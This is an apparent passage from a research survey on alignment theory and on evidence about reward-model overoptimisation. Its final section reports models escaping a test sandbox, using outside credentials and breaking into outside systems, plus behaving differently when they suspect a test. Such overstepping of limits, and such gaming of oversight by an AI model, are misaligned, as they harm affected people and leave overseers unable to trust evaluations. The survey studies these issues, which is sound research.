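An assistant that knows something about its users can give them different replies. If it describes charts only for screen-reader users, average utility rises to 0.40, from 0.25 under the best single policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound D to every named group at once, even when groups overlap and each person makes only one comparison. For a group whose members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with the paper's method and 1.28 with ordinary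 Nash learning. Personalisation doesn't help if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, or if everyone has to share one outcome, such as a clinic's opening hours.

### Behaviour fits many sets of preferences

These results assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot justify this assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Someone who always takes the lift may want to save effort, or may want exercise and keep giving in to temptation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, so even knowing what the person would do in every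 situation wouldn't be enough to tell what they want.

The same ambiguity affects the distortion model. If β and every utility changed sign, people would make the same choices, but the best reply would become the worst.

Suppose a machine has to pick the lift or the stairs for someone who values one at 1 and the other at −1, and it can't tell which one they prefer. If it always picks the lift, it risks a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1 whichever they prefer, and no policy can guarantee a lower one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

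Preferring the simplest explanation, as researchers often do, doesn't resolve such ambiguities. Reversing both the planner and the reward makes a description only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its opposite. The simplest account of all may be that the person follows certain habits and wants nothing. A realistic account has to be more complicated, because it has to explain details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

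Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs some "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they make mistakes. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and so must already share such assumptions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A choice made after long thought would then count for more than a hasty one. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related idea and expect it to be extremely difficult to apply.

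Theorems that compare a given proxy with a given U still hold, because they don't depend on how anyone learned U. But several remedies are affected. The off-switch result assumes that the overseer tends to stop bad actions, and using people's comparisons to repair a proxy requires a similar assumption.

### Values that resist a common scale

Even someone who understands her own values perfectly may have no utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better and also that they are not equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income abroad would make moving the better option, but she may still find neither better. A single number for each option can't represent this, because two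 numbers are either equal or one is larger. The loss from choosing one option over the other is then undefined.

People also apply different standards in different roles, such as parent and worker. When raters score a chatbot's replies, they usually judge how well it followed instructions, not how much the reply improved the world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should meet standards for its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. They accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people willingly trade quality against cost. But a machine that adds up rewards across many contexts gains by steering users towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

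Machines can also change what people value. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring how well a system satisfies people's preferences cannot show whether it respects people or shapes their wants. Suppose someone values documentaries at 5 and gossip at 2, and a recommender replaces her documentaries with gossip until she values documentaries at 2 and gossip at 6. Her status-quo loss is 5 − 2 = 3 by her old values and 2 − 6 = −4, a gain, by her new ones.

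The usual argument for adding up different people's utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If people and the machine all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. In the chart example, equal weights favour descriptions by 0.25 to 0.15, but doubling the other users' weight reverses the result, with 0.25 for descriptions and 0.30 against. Gölz and colleagues in effect set the weights by giving everyone the same β, so a person who chooses more consistently is treated as caring more.

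### Which theorems need a utility function?

Modellers can answer the objection about roles by letting U measure how well a system meets the standard for its role. The theorems still apply because ratings only approximate that standard, but "loss" then means falling short of the standard rather than a loss of welfare.

When values can't be compared, modellers can use an incomplete ranking, in which one outcome is better than another only if it is better by every value. They can handle disagreement the same way, by ranking one outcome above another only if it is better for every person. The table shows what happens to the main results.

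| Result | If people disagree | If behaviour doesn't identify preferences | If some outcomes are incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted attributes fall to their floors | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Neth's balance conditions imply a loss | Holds for each person whose ranking meets them | Holds, but people must judge the conditions directly | Holds, since they need only a ranking or the best states |
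| A quantiliser multiplies the risk of any event by at most 1/q | Holds, whatever each person counts as a disaster | Holds | Holds |
| Ideal loss is at most 2e | Holds for each person, with a different e | Holds, but behaviour alone can't reveal e | Fails without a numerical scale |
| Almost no proxy is unhackable | Holds for each person | Holds | Fails |
| An uncertain machine does best by deferring to a rational overseer | Holds only for the overseer's values | Fails without assumptions about the overseer's errors | Fails without a numerical scale |
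| Bounds on distortion | Hold for the average, not for each person | Fail without assumptions about how people choose | Fail |

Part of the finite model of Cross and colleagues still holds without numerical utilities. At their railway junction, the optimiser causes a crash because the proxy ranks the crash first, while people rank it last. But the share of states that a proxy gets wrong can be measured only if the proxy and true utility use the same scale. If a proxy halved every true utility, it would count as wrong about three of the four states, yet the machine would still choose the best one.

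Unhackability is easy to achieve when the ranking of outcomes is incomplete. If a proxy is a sum of freedom and security with positive weights, any change that lowers both also lowers the proxy, so the proxy never ranks the worse outcome higher. But this relies on a much weaker idea of harm. With a weight of 1 on freedom and 10 on security, a machine would give up five units of freedom for one unit of security, and this would not count as a loss because the ranking places neither outcome above the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to machines that behave this way because such machines reliably promote one outcome before people have decided which they prefer.

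## Do trained AI systems behave as the models predict?

To test these models on a trained AI system, researchers have to vary its capability or optimisation power and score the results on a measure other than the proxy. Asking people to score everything is expensive, so most experiments use a stand-in for true utility, such as a larger AI model or a reward function written for a simulation. The stand-in may differ from what people want.

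### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, developed the standard experimental design for language models. They replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which compared pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

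The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

- **Best-of-n selection:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The table applies the formula to two proxies with invented constants, both with α = 1.

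| Answers per question n | KL divergence | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

Past the peak, the ideal loss increases, but people are still better off than with the initial model until the gain reaches zero. The gain reaches zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak on the best-of-n curve, and at about 7.4 times on the reinforcement learning curve.

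Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not overoptimise more. It gained less because it started from a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

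Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true utility mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answer. Independent errors with thin tails can't explain the fall, because true utility would then keep rising with the proxy score.

In their experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar change in gold score, so a limit on divergence that is safe for one method may be too strict or too loose for another.

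### How much data the optimisation can use

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to DPO and similar training methods. Its gold measure was how often GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, preferred the trained model's answers to human-written ones. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

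Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their theory resembles the specification theorem in treating the values of different answers as independent draws. If σ is the standard deviation of gold scores, K the limit on KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, the gain is at most

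σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 8.7, so the gain can't exceed 4.2 standard deviations, even if K is raised above 8.7. Doubling this maximum would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with K, so designers who relax a KL limit can soon exceed what their data support.

Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy size, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But log M without the square root accounted for 99.0%, and statistical tests could not distinguish between the two for that proxy size. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the comparisons. The researchers selected among answers that a fixed model had already written,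 and they have not yet tested the formula on human preferences or on a model trained against the proxy.

### Sudden drops in true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations, three of which Laidlaw and colleagues later used to test limits on optimisation. In each simulation, the designers knew the true reward but trained the agent on a proxy. Pan and colleagues kept each proxy fixed and changed the agent's capability, measured mainly by the size of its neural network, which varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

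| Simulation | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | The fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic rules | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, small networks let their cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size blocked the entry ramp, which raised the average speed, as in the example from Laidlaw and colleagues.

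A Boltzmann optimiser with a fixed, finite set of options would not produce such a jump, because its average true utility changes smoothly with k. A larger network can produce one by adding options, just as the clinic's program changed its behaviour completely once it could send patients home untreated. Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which corresponds here to the action set.

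They also tested other kinds of capability. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered true reward. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, and true reward fell slightly. Delegation theory predicts that better information makes a machine with a fixed bias more helpful to people when it decides freely, but this agent's proxy omitted political cost altogether. One Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. It did no harm as networks grew, but longer training eventually lowered true reward, so a proxy that is safe as one kind of capability increases can fail as another does.

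Whether a fall in true reward counts as harm depends on how true reward is defined. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced patients' risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined true reward by expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. By that standard, a treatment that prevents one visit is worthwhile only if it uses fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who cares more about health than money might prefer the treatment that scored worse.

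The correlation between proxy and true reward was of little use for predicting these failures. In most cases it was still positive under the final policy, even where true reward had fallen. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

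### Consistent errors and random ones

Most of the theorems describe a machine that reliably pursues its proxy. A trained model may instead fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is consistent by giving them the same task at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. If the dosing program from delegation theory always gives 0.2 too much, its average squared error is 0.04, all from bias. If it gives 0.2 too much half the time and 0.2 too little the other half, the error is still 0.04, but all from variance. Averaging the doses from four independent attempts would reduce the error from variance to 0.01 but would not change the error from bias.

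Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder tasks take longer. But variance also made up a larger share of the error in longer attempts at the same task, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

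In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. This share can rise even when variance falls. If bias² falls from 0.04 to 0.004 and variance falls from 0.04 to 0.016, the total error falls by three quarters, but the variance share rises from 50% to 80%.

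Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, an optimiser moving towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended closer to that point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. The networks seem to have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

These results concern a different source of loss from most of the theorems. Ideal loss is at most the machine's shortfall from the highest proxy score plus twice the proxy's largest error. Random failures increase the shortfall. A theorem that assumes unlimited optimisation power sets the shortfall to zero, so it describes current models poorly on long tasks, where they often fall short of the highest score. Random failures can still do great harm if an action is irreversible, because nobody can then average over several attempts.

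The study provides little evidence about flawed proxies, because its tasks had clear correct answers and, in the researchers' view, no meaningful error in the training objective. They worry that a badly specified objective would eventually cause most of the errors, as more capable models made fewer errors of other kinds. The theorems about flawed proxies would then become more relevant as models improved.

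### When training on the true costs backfires

The shortfall can also depend on the training objective itself. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested the common practice of building the human costs of errors into training. In their main example, a neural network learns to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a missed case costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. They compared two methods:

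- **Weighted training:** penalise errors on pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily during training.
- **Later adjustment:** train without the weights, then convert the network's predictions to reflect the costs.

The researchers judged both networks by the weighted loss on X-rays held back for testing. The network adjusted later did better in all five runs and after every pass through the training data, even though the other had trained on that same loss. The result was the same when networks of another type classified pictures from CIFAR, a standard image collection.

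Autor and colleagues explain this by separating learning from choosing. The weights lead the network to choose correctly once it has estimated the probability of pneumonia, but they weaken its incentive to learn that probability. If the true probability is q, the prediction that minimises a weighted logarithmic loss is 99q/(99q + 1 − q). Patients with probabilities of 10% and 90% then get predictions of 91.7% and 99.9%, so telling them apart reduces the loss much less. Without the weights, the network learns to distinguish 10% from 90%, and a doctor can account for the harm from each kind of error afterwards by treating anyone whose probability is above 1%.

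In most of the earlier models, the proxy varies while capability stays fixed, so a proxy identical to true utility is always best. But in this experiment, changing the objective also changed how much the machine learned. The evidence covers two applications, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted training has improved performance on some benchmarks.

### Does misbehaviour rise from one generation to the next?

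Developers now measure misbehaviour in each new model, so their results can show whether it becomes more common as models become more capable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports one such test by Anthropic. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping it. The table shows how often each model used login credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

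| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Misbehaviour fell across the three Mythos models while capability rose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that it matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in the company's cybersecurity tests. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding security flaws. More capable models were also better aligned in an earlier comparison. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than its predecessor on most measures but less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models.

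This does not contradict the theorems in which greater capability raises human loss, because those theorems hold the proxy fixed, as Pan and colleagues did in their experiments. In practice, a developer can change the training between generations. Loss can fall if better training reduces the errors in the objective faster than more capable systems exploit them.

Expected harm is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the average harm when a model misbehaves. The rate fell by a factor of about 13 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, but expected harm would still rise if the average harm grew by more than that. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that destructive actions had fallen to 0.8% from 25% two generations before, but that Anthropic argued the model's greater capability made the remaining failures more severe. The blogger thezvi adds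 in *Claude Mythos* that people are likely to give a more capable model more important tasks and supervise it less.

The measured rate of unauthorised actions by AI systems depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs (21%) by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity that found four break-ins to outside systems, or one per 120 million records. Many of those records came from settings where a break-in was impossible, so this figure doesn't measure the risk in a cybersecurity test. Neither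 rate measures how much the affected people lost.

Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" when it released Mythos 5.1, even though that model left the sandbox less often than Mythos 5. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Low rates are harder to interpret if models behave differently when they suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic therefore considers the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites an audit in which investigators examined the models' internal activity. They linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos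 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour.

Tests could greatly understate misbehavior if models behave better when they suspect a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it is suspicious. If it is suspicious in 43% of scenarios and misbehaves in 3.1% of all scenarios, its rate when it suspects nothing is 3.1/0.57, or 5.4%. If it is suspicious in 95% of scenarios and the overall rate is still 3.1%, that rate is 62%. Tests could also overstate misbehavior, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, the models had instructions stating that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

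Even an accurate rate for today's models might not predict how the next generation will behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The traffic agents' behaviour changed in this way when their networks passed a certain size.
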